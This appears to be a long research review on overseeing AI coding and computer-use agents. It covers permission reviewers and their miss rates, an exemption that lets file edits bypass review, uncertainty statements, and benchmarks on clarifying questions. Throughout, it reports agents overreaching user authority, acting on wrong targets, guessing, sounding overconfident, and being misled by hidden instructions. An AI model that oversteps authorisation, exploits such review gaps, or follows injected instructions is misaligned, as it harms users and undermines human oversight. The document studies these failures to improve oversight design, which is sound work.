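When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, control returns to the user, or the process ends if no user is available. Some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, are meant to stay blocked even if the user asks for them in the conversation, so the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

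A user who takes over after three blocks may have spent the previous hour on something else. The blocks are a useful sign that something is wrong, but they aren't independent of each other, because a reviewer that has misinterpreted what the user authorised will probably make the same mistake each time the agent tries again.

### How often the reviewer is wrong

Anthropic tested the system on 10,000 tool calls from its employees' ordinary work, and it blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed 17% of 52 real cases of overreach, though with so few cases the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so they exclude overreach that nobody noticed.

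In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but misjudged the user's consent. For example, it treated "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) introduces a benchmark that tests this kind of judgement by keeping the action the same and changing only the evidence that someone authorised it. A reviewer that approves or rejects everything therefore gets half the cases wrong.

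An independent test, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), gave much worse results. The researchers wrote 128 tasks in which the user's goal was clear but the exact target, reach or risk of the action wasn't, then judged 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that went beyond the user's authority (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%).

Many misses happened because the reviewer never received the action. Edits to project files, which skip review, made up 36.8% of the total. In clean-up tasks, agents often edited these files directly when the expected command was unavailable, and the miss rate reached 92.9%. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tested a version of Claude Code from the autumn and describes the same exemption for files in the working folder, so the gap has persisted.

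The reviewer also did badly on the 160 actions that reached it. The table compares these results with Anthropic's and includes d′ calculated from the published rates.

| | Anthropic's tests | Ambiguous tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful or unauthorised actions blocked | 83% | 29.7% |
| Harmless actions blocked | 0.4% | 31.9% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | about 3.6 | about 0 |

On the ambiguous tasks, the reviewer blocked unauthorised actions no more often than authorised ones. Ji and colleagues point out that this doesn't contradict Anthropic's figures, because the tests covered different work. Anthropic compared known overreach with everyday commands, which are easier to tell apart. The ambiguous tasks focus on cases where a careful person might also want to ask the user. Anthropic has since changed the reviewer, giving it more information about the project. After one round of changes, its miss rate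 on artificial attacks written by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, fell from 12% to 7%, but that result doesn't show how it would now handle an unclear instruction.

Evidence from real projects looks more favourable to auto mode. Anthropic compared flagged sessions and found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. It counted harm as serious if it scored at least 7 on a ten-point scale, roughly the level of deleting rows from a live database. The rate was also lower in auto mode at the other levels tested.

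These are shares of flagged sessions, however, and the sample included only accounts that had agreed to share data. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions and 24 of them ended in serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 auto-mode sessions and 381 manual ones, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 2.4% and 6.3% even though both modes were equally safe. We can't rule this out without knowing how many sessions of each kind were flagged. Users also chose which mode to use, which could have skewed the comparison.

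### What the message says

Current products often give little explanation when they refer an action back to a person. Microsoft describes an example in its preview documentation for Copilot Studio, a product for building agents. If an agent operating a computer needs confirmation or more information, it emails a designated reviewer. The email names the agent and the tool, links to the activity record, gives a deadline and includes a box for the reply. To answer a request for confirmation, the reviewer types "Yes" or "No". If nobody answers, the work stays paused until the deadline, then stops.

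The request has no main field for a rule, a level of risk or the user's original instruction. It normally goes to the person who set up the tool, who may not know what the agent's current user wanted. That reviewer could open the activity record to find out, but typing "Yes" is much quicker.

OpenAI's products handled checks differently in Michael and Roesner's walkthrough. Codex had an automated review setting that was off by default. In chat mode, ChatGPT refused to send an email that imitated a hidden instruction, citing "OpenAI's safety checks". This kind of refusal prevents the action but gives the user nothing to decide. If the check is wrong, as it was for this harmless test message, the user has to find another way to send the email.

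The message would be more useful if it cited the user's rule about tax records and counted the likely receipts, because the user could check both. A label such as "High risk" would be harder to check, and "Recommended: deny" would suggest what to decide.

### Whether a flag helps people judge

Yan's experiment gives some evidence about the simplest kind of flag, a request passed to a person without a reason. Participants with the automated reviewer knew that it handled actions it classified as fitting the task and referred uncertain cases to them. Seven of their ten prompts were for overreach, compared with seven of 18 for people who reviewed every request themselves. If participants with the reviewer had treated a prompt as a warning, they should have denied more of the overreaching requests than the other group did. They approved 46.1% of them, compared with 40.3% in the other group, a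 difference that could be due to chance.

The flag therefore didn't noticeably improve judgement. However, participants learned about the reviewer only from the instructions at the start, and the prompts looked the same in both groups. They also couldn't tell how often the reviewer was right. A visible label might have had more effect, but in the study by Li and colleagues, most people remained unaware of any problem even when a dialog halted the work over suspicious output.

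In the automated design in Yan's study, the software sent every overreaching action to people for approval, so overreach went through only when they approved it. If the software had blocked all ten requests it sent them, no overreach would have gone through, but three of the 11 necessary actions would also have failed, including the airport taxi. Human review is useful here only if people can approve necessary actions like the taxi without also approving overreaching ones like the lounge pass.

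Published experiments on agents haven't isolated the effect of citing a rule or giving a verdict. Hossain and colleagues found that reviewers approved fewer unsafe actions when statements described consequences without giving a verdict, but all the statements were true. They propose testing deliberately wrong or incomplete summaries to see whether reviewers catch them.

*Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that a false claim from an earlier screening could change an AI judge's verdict even when the judge could inspect the evidence. Measures that reduced this influence could also remove helpful corrections. People may behave differently, but designers face the same tradeoff, because a message strong enough to correct a mistaken reviewer can also mislead one who was right.

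Research on automated alerts in other settings, such as Akhawe and Felt's data on browser warnings, suggests that people take an alert's reliability into account. An agent's flags could easily be unreliable. If an automated reviewer had Anthropic's error rates and 10 of 10,000 actions were harmful, it would catch about eight of them but also block 40 harmless actions, so only about 17% of its blocks would be justified.

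### Reading the absence of a flag

Users may also stop checking an agent's actions when no flag appears. Researchers who study alarms call this reliance, and distinguish it from compliance, which means acting when the alarm sounds. An agent's user could do badly at both by approving flagged actions without scrutiny and never checking the rest.

How reassured a user should be when the reviewer doesn't block an action depends on the work. At the error rates Anthropic reported, the reviewer lets through 17% of harmful actions and 99.6% of harmless ones, so an action that passes is about one-sixth as likely to be harmful as it was before the check. On the ambiguous tasks, the reviewer let through 70.3% of unauthorised actions and 68.1% of authorised ones, so passing was almost no evidence that an action was authorised, and both kinds would look the same on screen.

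Microsoft's documentation warns that requests may not appear when a person would want a pause, and that nobody should rely on them as a safety fail-safe. Someone watching an agent work is unlikely to see this warning in the documentation.

No experiment on agents has directly measured whether people take a missing flag as proof of safety. A study could show some users a log that marks each action as "checked" or "not checked", show others the same log without the marks, and compare how often each group finds a harmful file edit that bypassed review. The marks might direct attention to unchecked actions, but they might also make people too confident in actions labelled "checked", including those the reviewer got wrong.

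## How people respond to statements of uncertainty

When no check flags an action, the agent's own statement of doubt may be the only hint that something is wrong. Suppose the agent tidying the inbox writes, "I'm fairly sure none of these 412 messages is a receipt." That sentence helps the user only if three things are true:

- **The model's internal estimate tracks its errors.** The model is less sure about batches that contain receipts than about batches that don't.
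- **The words express that estimate.** The phrase "fairly sure" appears when the estimate is fairly high, and not out of habit.
- **The user reads the words as intended.** If the phrase stands for an 80% chance, a user who takes it to mean 99% will check too little.

Most of the experiments concern the last two links, and nearly all of them used answers from chatbots, not actions by agents.

### Calibration in numbers

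Suppose the agent sorts 100 messages, stating 90% confidence for 50 of them and 60% for the other 50, and a person then checks them all. If the agent sorted 45 of the first 50 and 30 of the other 50 correctly, it is perfectly calibrated. If it sorted only 35 of the first 50 correctly, its accuracy on those was 70%, so it was overconfident about them by 20 percentage points.

Researchers often summarise such gaps as the expected calibration error, which averages them according to the number of cases in each group. For the overconfident agent, that gives

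(50/100) × |0.90 − 0.70| + (50/100) × |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.10

To be useful, stated confidence has to be well calibrated and also higher for correct outputs than for wrong ones. An agent that sorts 75 of the 100 messages correctly and states 75% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but the user can't tell which messages to open.

Statements of uncertainty attached to answers at random can reduce a user's trust in a chatbot without helping the user tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a chatbot is right half the time, and a user accepts 85% of its right answers and 65% of its wrong ones. The user then decides correctly, by accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one, 60% of the time. If a random "I'm not sure" lowers both acceptance rates by 10 percentage points, to 75% and 55%, the user still decides correctly 60% of the time. If the chatbot were right 90% of the time,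 the same change would reduce correct decisions from 80% to 72%, because most of the extra rejections would be of right answers.

This example assumes that the user can only accept or reject an answer. A user who responds to a hedge by looking up the answer could catch errors even when the hedges are random.

### First-person and impersonal doubt

That seems to have happened in an experiment that Kim, Liao and colleagues reported in *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024). They asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any resources they liked. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, half of which were wrong. One of these three groups saw no expressions of doubt. In the other two, a random half of the answers opened with one, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems like") or impersonally ("It's not clear, but it seems like").

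| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer agreed with the AI's | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Correct final answers | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Willingness to use the AI (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

First-person hedges such as "I'm not sure" lowered people's agreement and confidence and raised their accuracy, all by statistically significant amounts. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear" had smaller effects that could be due to chance. But the two wordings differed significantly from each other only in how willing people were to use the system, so this is weak evidence that first-person hedges work better.

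Because half the AI's answers were wrong and every question had two possible answers, we can estimate how often people ended up with the AI's wrong answer. It is the agreement rate minus the accuracy rate plus 50 points, or about 67% without hedges and 52% with first-person ones. People without the AI gave the same wrong answers about 34% of the time, so the hedges removed nearly half of the extra errors. Agreement with the AI's right answers stayed at around 95% or higher. (These figures are rough, since the published percentages are estimates from a statistical model.)

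Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so the hedges couldn't have shown people which answers were wrong. They seem to have worked by making people check the answers. People in the first-person group said they had searched the internet themselves for 34.1% of the hedged answers and 23.0% of the others. Their accuracy was about the same on both kinds of answer, which suggests that the hedges made them warier of the system as a whole.

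People without the AI did their own searches on 92.9% of questions, finished faster and scored slightly higher than any other group. So the statements of uncertainty mostly undid the harm from an unreliable system. With a more accurate system, people would have fewer errors to catch by being more cautious, but they would still spend time checking.

Microsoft has since included first-person hedges in its design guidance as a way to reduce overreliance. It warns that such measures can backfire and advises designers to test them with their own users.

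### Models that rarely admitted doubt

The researchers wrote the hedges in that experiment, but models of the time produced few on their own. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) put 284 multiple-choice questions to nine models available in 2023. Only 5% of the answers expressed any certainty or doubt with an ordinary prompt, compared with 65% when the prompt asked for it.

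The models expressed certainty more often than doubt. Their wording was somewhat informative, because 53% of their confident answers were right, compared with 32% of their doubtful ones and the 25% expected from guessing.

The researchers then had 25 people play a trivia game about capital cities with an AI called Marvin. Players saw only the opening words of each answer, such as "I'm certain it's", and chose whether to rely on Marvin or look up the answer later. They relied on Marvin after nearly 90% of the confident openings and chose to look up the answer after about 90% of the doubtful ones. They also relied on Marvin after nearly 90% of plain openings, such as "The answer is". If people treat plain statements as confident ones, a model that rarely expresses uncertainty will seem sure of almost everything.

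Relying on a right answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking the answer up scored zero. Relying on an answer with a 53% chance of being right would earn 0.06 points on average, barely more than looking it up. An agent's wrong action can easily do more harm than a right one does good, so relying on an agent at the same odds could leave the user worse off.

In other versions of the game, players learned after each of 50 questions whether Marvin had been right. When Marvin was confidently wrong five times in the first 20 questions, players scored lower, and their scores stayed lower over the remaining 30, even though Marvin's wording again matched its accuracy.

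Zhou and colleagues trace much of this overconfidence to training on human feedback, because the people who rate models' answers tend to prefer ones that don't express uncertainty. That fits the medical experiment, where first-person hedges improved people's accuracy but made them less willing to use the system. A company that follows its users' preferences could remove hedges that make those users more accurate.

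The percentages for 2023 models don't describe current models, but more recent research suggests that overconfidence has persisted. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a study that compared people with four language models on tasks such as trivia and predicting football results. Both the people and the models tended to overestimate how well they would do.

Models may now hedge more often. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) found hedging phrases in 62% of the chatbot Grok's responses in a collection of real conversations. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 5%, because a long conversational answer has far more room for a "might" or a "probably" than a multiple-choice answer. A model that hedges everything also gives users as little guidance as one that never hedges, so more hedging isn't necessarily better.

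### What models know and what people think they know

A model's internal estimate of whether its answer is correct can be more accurate than the confidence it expresses in words. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared the two, first measuring the models' internal confidence. For multiple-choice questions, they recorded the probabilities the model assigned to the four options. For short-answer questions, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and recorded the probability it assigned to "true".

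The researchers then showed 301 people the models' explanations, but not these probabilities, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. This allowed them to measure two gaps:

- The calibration gap is the difference between people's confidence in the answers and the model's own confidence.
- The discrimination gap is the difference in how well people and the model can tell right answers from wrong ones.

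People overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the models' ordinary explanations. In comments to UC Irvine (2025), Steyvers called this a disconnect between models' knowledge and people's beliefs about it.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and the confidence expressed at the start of each one. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Both gaps narrowed when the wording matched the model's internal confidence.

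A developer can therefore improve people's judgement with information the model already has. People became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more cautious. However, the researchers chose questions across a wide range of model confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. In ordinary use, doubtful answers may be rarer and harder to pick out.

The finding about length may also apply to agents. An agent that gives three paragraphs of reasons for deleting a folder might seem more certain than one that gives a single line, even if both are equally likely to be wrong.

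### The same phrase in different settings

Matching each phrase to a probability may still not be enough, because people don't read phrases in isolation. *REL-A.I.* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), by several of the researchers behind the Marvin game, used the game again in three experiments with 50 people each. It kept the expressions of confidence the same and changed the setting.

People relied less on a moderately confident phrase, such as "I believe it's", when the AI usually sounded certain than when it usually sounded unsure. This is reasonable, since doubt from a normally confident source suggests that the answer is more likely to be wrong. Designers therefore can't assign one fixed meaning to "I believe". People also relied about 10% more on answers to questions involving calculation, even though the wording was no more confident.

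Friendly greetings such as "I'm happy to help!" had a smaller effect. They made the AI seem much warmer but raised reliance by an average of only 1.7%. Reliance also differed by 30% depending on how competent people thought the AI was. That figure compares people who had formed different impressions of the same AI, so it doesn't show how much a designer could change reliance by making an AI sound competent.

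People also learn from what happens after they rely on a statement. Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Missing Pieces*, studied this with 51 drivers for ride and delivery apps, who tried a tool that suggested when to work and estimated their earnings from past data. The drivers saw one of four versions:

- an average for the week
- an average for each day
- a range from a bad week (the 10th percentile) to a good one (the 90th)
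- the same range with more cautious wording, describing what "a driver following this schedule" would earn on average

All four also showed estimates for each hour. If such ranges are well calibrated, actual earnings should fall inside them about eight times out of ten.

Drivers trusted the tool more when it showed ranges, although the researchers had expected ranges to reduce trust by making its errors more visible. The cautious wording and the daily estimates made drivers more willing to rely on the tool even when their trust was low. Drivers also trusted it more when their earnings felt at least as high as the estimate. This difference was about half a point on a five-point scale at first and shrank over the week.

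These results seem to conflict with the medical experiment, where hedging reduced reliance. This may be because "I'm not sure" suggests that the system might not know the answer, whereas a range of earnings reflects variation that drivers already know about. But the driver study was small, with about 13 drivers for each version, and only 33 of the 51 finished all seven days. The researchers also counted drivers who skipped the next day's survey as no longer relying on the tool, although some may have just been busy.

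### Words, percentages and highlighting

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) compared formats on a larger scale by showing each of 5,151 American adults a screenshot of one answer from a chatbot. The answers were about caring for a plant, solving a physics problem or taking a drug for high blood pressure. Some were wrong, including one that gave a starting dose five times too high.

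In the June 2025 experiment, some screenshots had a "high" or "low" confidence label, either as plain text or in a more prominent bubble. Others had a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, or source icons with a sentence expressing confidence or doubt. A control group saw only the answer.

People rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 out of 5 on average and low-confidence answers at 3.62. This small difference didn't depend reliably on the format. Ratings of right and wrong answers differed by about the same amount, so people weren't good at spotting errors, and the confidence indicators changed their opinions only slightly.

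People who did not yet know whether the answer was right trusted the chatbot a little more with text labels than with percentages. In separate interviews with eight chatbot users, most had preferred percentages because they seemed more exact. Neither result shows which format leads to better decisions, since higher trust could be a bad sign and people may not prefer the format that helps them.

The choice of indicator no longer affected trust once people knew whether the answer was right, which is unsurprising because they no longer needed an estimate. Trust fell further when the answer had carried a high-confidence indicator, though this may be partly because the indicator had raised trust to begin with.

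In both this experiment and the medical one, the stated confidence was unrelated to whether the answer was right. This design is good for measuring how people react to a statement, but it can't show how much a calibrated statement would help them. Steyvers and colleagues tested that more directly.

The interviews may explain why the indicators had so little effect. Some people thought a percentage meant the chance that the answer was correct. Others thought it meant the share of the answer that was accurate, or how closely the answer followed its source. One assumed that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she didn't need to check it herself. Several people switched between meanings during the interview.

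These readings could lead to very different decisions about an agent. Suppose a permission prompt gives 99% confidence for deleting 412 messages. If 99% is the chance that the whole deletion is right, the user has little reason to worry. If it is the chance that each message is sorted correctly, about four messages are probably wrong, and the chance that all 412 are right is less than 2% (0.99⁴¹², assuming independent errors). Writing "probably about four mistakes" in the prompt would avoid this confusion.

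Designers can also mark the uncertain parts of an answer. Warren and colleagues cite one study in which highlighting text according to how likely it was to be factual made answers easier to check and increased trust. In another, highlighting uncertain passages reduced overreliance but also led people to reject more correct answers. Kim and colleagues describe a study of a music recommender that expressed confidence through words and colour, in which accurate signals raised trust the most without encouraging overreliance.

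The usefulness of highlighting also depends on what is highlighted. A model may give a word a low probability just because several other words would have worked equally well, so a highlight based on that probability may mark correct text. Highlights can instead mark text that the person will probably need to change. Warren and colleagues cite a study in which highlighting code that programmers were likely to edit helped them finish faster.

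Marking the 38 possible receipts in the inbox would do the same. The user could open a few of them, whereas with only a figure of 91% for the whole batch, they would have to search through 412 messages. This is an inference from text and code, but it fits the earlier suggestion, based on coding agents, that reviewers do better when they have something concrete to check.

### Hedges in real conversations

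People in experiments know they are being studied, which may make them more careful. Biswas and Lin instead studied ordinary use, analyzing 489,283 pairs of a chatbot's response and the user's next message. A language model classified each user's message as accepting the response, checking it (for example, by asking for a source) or challenging it. When the response made a checkable claim, 28.7% of users checked or challenged it.

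Hedges made little difference to whether users checked or challenged a response. After adjustment for topic, model, response length and other factors, the ratio of checking to accepting was 1.10 times as high when the response contained a hedge. If users checked 10 unhedged responses for every 70 they accepted, they would check about 11 hedged responses for every 70 they accepted. The ratio of challenging to accepting was 1.04 times as high with a hedge.

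The pattern was different in conversations about technical problems, which are closer to the work of coding agents. Hedges there were associated with slightly more checking but about 14% less challenging, relative to accepting. Users may respond to a hedge by asking a follow-up question when they would have disputed a flat statement.

The study can't show that hedges caused any of this. Models probably hedge more on difficult questions, where users might question the response anyway, so the true effect could be even smaller. But the records don't show what users did outside the conversation. Someone who responded to a hedge by searching online, as many did in the medical experiment, could appear to have accepted the response.

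### From answers to actions

These findings are about answers, so applying them to the actions of AI agents requires inference. The most useful clue is probably that hedges helped in the medical experiment because they led people to check. An answer does no harm until somebody uses it, so the reader has time to look it up first. An agent's user has time to check only if the agent waits before acting.

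The user also needs some way to check what the agent is unsure about. If the agent says it isn't sure whether `python3 setup.py` is safe, a developer can read the file. A user who can't read code can only become more reluctant to approve, as in the example with random hedges.

What the user should do also depends on what the agent is unsure about. In the inbox task, it might be any of these:

| The doubt concerns | Example | What would settle it |
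|---|---|---|
| The user's intention | Whether "needed for this year's tax return" includes receipts for donations | Asking the user |
| The state of the world | Whether 38 of the messages are receipts | Opening the messages |
| The effect of the action | Whether the mail server keeps deleted messages | Checking the server's settings, or archiving the messages instead |

A statement such as "I'm 80% sure this is right" doesn't show which of these doubts it refers to. A user might carefully open several messages when the problem was that deletion is permanent. The agent could settle some of these doubts itself, for instance by reading the 38 messages before it interrupts anyone. Doubt about the user's intention is different, and the agent can usually express it better with a question than with a percentage.

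Checking whether an agent is calibrated is also harder than checking a model's calibration on a quiz, because actions have no answer key. Somebody has to decide whether each action was what the user wanted and whether it had side effects. Developers could adapt the method that Steyvers and colleagues used for short answers by asking the model whether its proposed action is right and measuring the probability it assigns to "yes". But a model that has misunderstood the task may misjudge the action for the same reason. In the invoice example, an agent misled by hidden instructions could be completely confident that it should send the file.

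Someone who sees "98% sure" in every prompt during a long task could reasonably expect the finished work to be much more reliable than it is. An agent that is 98% sure of each of 20 steps, with independent errors, has only about a 67% chance of getting them all right.

An agent can also note a doubt and continue anyway, as the models in the shopping experiment by Shimizu and colleagues often did. Better wording can't help if the user never sees the doubt, so the harness would need a rule that makes the agent pause when it has certain doubts.

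Users may also misread a prompt that expresses no doubt. Players of the trivia game trusted plain statements about as much as confident ones, and most permission prompts are plain statements. If an agent hedged only occasionally, users might trust its other prompts even more, much as the ticks in Magentic-UI may have made people too sure of wrong answers. If it hedged in every prompt, users would probably stop noticing the hedges. A developer could see 40 hedged prompts in a morning, while each person in the medical experiment saw only four hedged answers.

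An experiment could test whether reviewers use the information in statements of confidence or only react to their tone. Reviewers would see the same long series of permission prompts in three versions: with no statements of confidence, with statements attached at random, and with statements that match the agent's actual accuracy. If the random and accurate statements reduced approvals of unsafe and legitimate actions equally, reviewers would only be reacting to the tone. If the accurate statements mainly reduced approvals of unsafe actions, reviewers would be using the information.

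## Agents that ask questions before acting

If the agent tidying the inbox doesn't know whether "needed for this year's tax return" covers receipts for donations, it can ask. Unlike a permission prompt, a clarifying question requests information the agent lacks, often by offering alternatives. A user can't answer "Should I keep receipts for donations, or only for business expenses?" with a reflexive "yes", so even someone used to clicking "Allow" has to read at least part of the question. The user can still choose carelessly, but a careful answer gives the agent information that a click on "Allow" couldn't.

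### Three wordings of the same doubt

Suppose a developer tells a coding agent to "delete the old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a software project, and merging it adds its changes to the main version. Nobody has touched 14 of the branches for three months. Nine of those are already merged, and the other five contain work that exists nowhere else. The agent could raise its doubt in three ways (the wordings are invented):

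| Message | What the developer can correct |
|---|---|
| "Warning: deleting branches may cause loss of work." | Nothing, except by stopping the agent |
| "Delete 14 branches untouched for three months? Yes or no." | Whether the deletion happens |
| "By 'old', do you mean the 9 merged branches, or all 14 untouched for three months, including 5 with unmerged work?" | What "old" means |

The warning would be true of almost any deletion, so it doesn't help the developer find the problem. The yes-or-no request is specific, but a developer who was thinking of merged branches might assume it covers only those and say yes. Saying no would save the five unmerged branches but wouldn't tell the agent which ones to delete. The choice between two readings shows the developer how much the readings differ.

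Neither option in the agent's question specifies whether it should also delete the copies on the team's shared server, so the developer could answer correctly and the agent could still delete copies that nobody wanted deleted.

### Small doubts over many steps

If an agent gets each step right with probability 0.98 and its errors are independent, it has about a 67% chance of getting all of 20 steps right, but only about a 36% chance over 50 steps (0.98⁵⁰).

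This calculation assumes that errors are independent, which is often a poor assumption. One misunderstanding can spoil several steps, so errors may cluster in a few runs and leave more runs without any. The agent or the user can also catch and repair errors. If they repair half of all errors in time, the chance of a correct result rises to about 61% (0.99⁵⁰). Some errors can't be repaired, such as deleting a branch that nobody can restore.

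An agent is rarely equally reliable at every step. Suppose 45 of a task's 50 steps are each 99.5% reliable, and the other five, which depend on what the user meant, are each only 85% reliable. The average reliability is about 98%, but the chance of getting every step right is about 35%. Asking five questions that settle the doubtful steps would raise that chance to 80%, while using the five questions to settle ordinary steps would raise it to only 36%.

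### How often Claude Code stops to ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares Claude Code's questions with users' interruptions in 500,000 interactive sessions. Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and its questions increased faster than interruptions as tasks became more complex. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

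Anthropic gives exact rates only in a chart. According to Cosmic, a software company that summarised the findings, Claude Code asked questions in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks, and users interrupted it in 7.1%. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops. If the 16.4% figure is right, the agent asked questions in fewer than 8.2% of turns on the simplest tasks.

Anthropic also had Claude sort the reasons for stopping. The most common were:

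| Reason Claude Code stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

So only about half of these stops resemble the question about branches, and some are ordinary requests for permission.

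An agent that asks more questions on harder tasks seems to have some sense of its own uncertainty, but this doesn't show that the questions were necessary. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Code may stop at the wrong moments and that product features such as planning mode may affect how often it asks. The most common reason users interrupted, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Some of those interruptions may have supplied answers to questions the agent should have asked.

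### Whether agents ask at the right time

Researchers remove information from a task to test whether the agent notices. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) did this with 300 database and software tasks, each with three to five gaps. For example, one request was to count "quick pit stops" but didn't define "quick". The agents could ask a simulated person for help, who answered only questions about the gaps.

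| Model | Gaps missed (database) | Irrelevant questions (database) | Gaps missed (software) | Irrelevant questions (software) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 45% | 77% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77% | 46% | 73% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% | 64% | 64% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39% | 46% | 65% | 74% |

Claude Opus 4.6 had the best result on the database tasks. It solved 90.7% of them in at least one of three attempts when it had all the information, but 39.3% when it had to ask for what was missing. The measured share of irrelevant questions may be too high, because the simulated person rejected even sensible questions if they weren't about the prepared gaps.

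Many gaps become visible only once the work has begun. Claude Opus 4.6 found 11% of the gaps when it had only the task description and 61% when it could also explore the database. An agent that asks all its questions at the start would therefore miss most of the gaps.

When agents don't ask questions, they often guess. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave five combinations of model and coding agent 69 routine maintenance tasks, such as deleting stale branches. They wrote each instruction in 32 versions that varied how clearly it stated the action, the target and the possible damage. Depending on the combination, 55.8% to 67.8% of runs affected the wrong object or went further than necessary, although the paper's introduction gives this range as a share of only the runs in which the agent acted. Vague descriptions of the target, such as "the old one", were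 the main cause of actions on the wrong object. The agents were barely less likely to act when there were signs that a mistake would affect a shared or live system.

An agent could avoid such guesses by never acting, so *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks. In each pair, the agent should complete one task and refuse or ask about the other, so an agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pairs right. The best of the 17 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right, and 13 models got less than half.

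A question is useful only if the agent asks it before taking the step that depends on the answer. Some agents objected too late. When told to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next one, they cancelled the flight and only then reported that no suitable seat was available.

More recent models still rarely ask questions. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek V4 versions, on 48 tasks with unclear or missing information. Each model ran in four harnesses, the software that lets a model act as an agent. In three harnesses, the agents asked questions in about 9% to 11% of runs on average. In the fourth, the same models asked in 26.6% of runs, so the harness can considerably affect how often a model asks.

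Nobody answered these questions, so the researchers estimated the benefit by assuming that an agent that asked would then do as well as it did with full instructions. Questions would have raised the success rate from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2% when a restriction was missing. In the second case, the agents finished 77.5% of tasks while breaking rules they hadn't been told about. An agent with a clear goal and working tools may have no reason to suspect that a rule exists, so clarifying questions can't replace firm limits on what it may do.

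### What instructions and training change

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents ask less when interrupting the user seems burdensome. It ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on incomplete tasks 300 times with a simulated user, changing only what the instructions said about that user. The last column shows how much further the agent got when it could ask than when it couldn't.

| Description of the user | Questions asked | Gain in progress |
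|---|---|---|
| None | 186 | 23.3 points |
| Busy, interrupt only to prevent a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 points |
| Working on other things but available | 241 | 23.8 points |
| Waiting to answer, so don't guess | 266 | 25.6 points |

Compared with describing the user as busy, giving no description added 62 questions and 6.6 points. Describing the user as waiting added another 80 questions but only 2.3 more points. Telling an agent to ask freely can therefore take up a lot of a person's time for little benefit.

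Models also differ in how readily they ask questions. On tasks that involved many different tools, GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of attempts and Gemini 3 Flash in 50%. Another model judged the attempts, across all tasks, that included at least one question. It found that GPT-5.2 asked too much in 38% of its attempts and too little in 21%, while Gemini 3 Flash asked too much in 8% and too little in 31%.

Instructions alone may not teach a model which questions to ask. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) found that prompted models either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. The paper introduces a training method that rewards a question according to how much the user's reply helps the model reach the right answer, and separately rewards the model for asking only when the query is ambiguous.

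Other training results are encouraging. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for each relevant question and for the share of gaps it found, and penalised irrelevant or repeated questions. After training, the model found more gaps, asked fewer irrelevant questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also helped with software tasks, and vice versa, which suggests that the model learned something general about when to ask. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), a model trained to ask relevant questions that users could answer did about as well as GPT-5 on software tasks with incomplete instructions, and asked an average of 3.0 questions compared with GPT-5's 5.1. Both studies used simulated users, though, and a real user may be away or not know the answer.

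### What people do after they answer

*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined how answering questions affects people. Half of the 180 adults recruited online used a chat assistant that made recommendations immediately, and the other half used one that asked two questions first. Each participant made three everyday decisions with fixed requirements, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip. One recommendation met every requirement, and the other two each broke one.

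The questions were about preferences, such as whether participants wanted to install the lock themselves. The recommendation always matched the participant's answer, but it could still break a requirement, for example by involving a two-week wait when the deadline was one week.

| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct recommendation unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty recommendation unchanged | 39% | 52% |
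| Pointed out the fault | 38% | 30% |
| Time spent reviewing a recommendation | 80.7 s | 55.0 s |
| Felt a need to double-check (1–7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Satisfaction (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |

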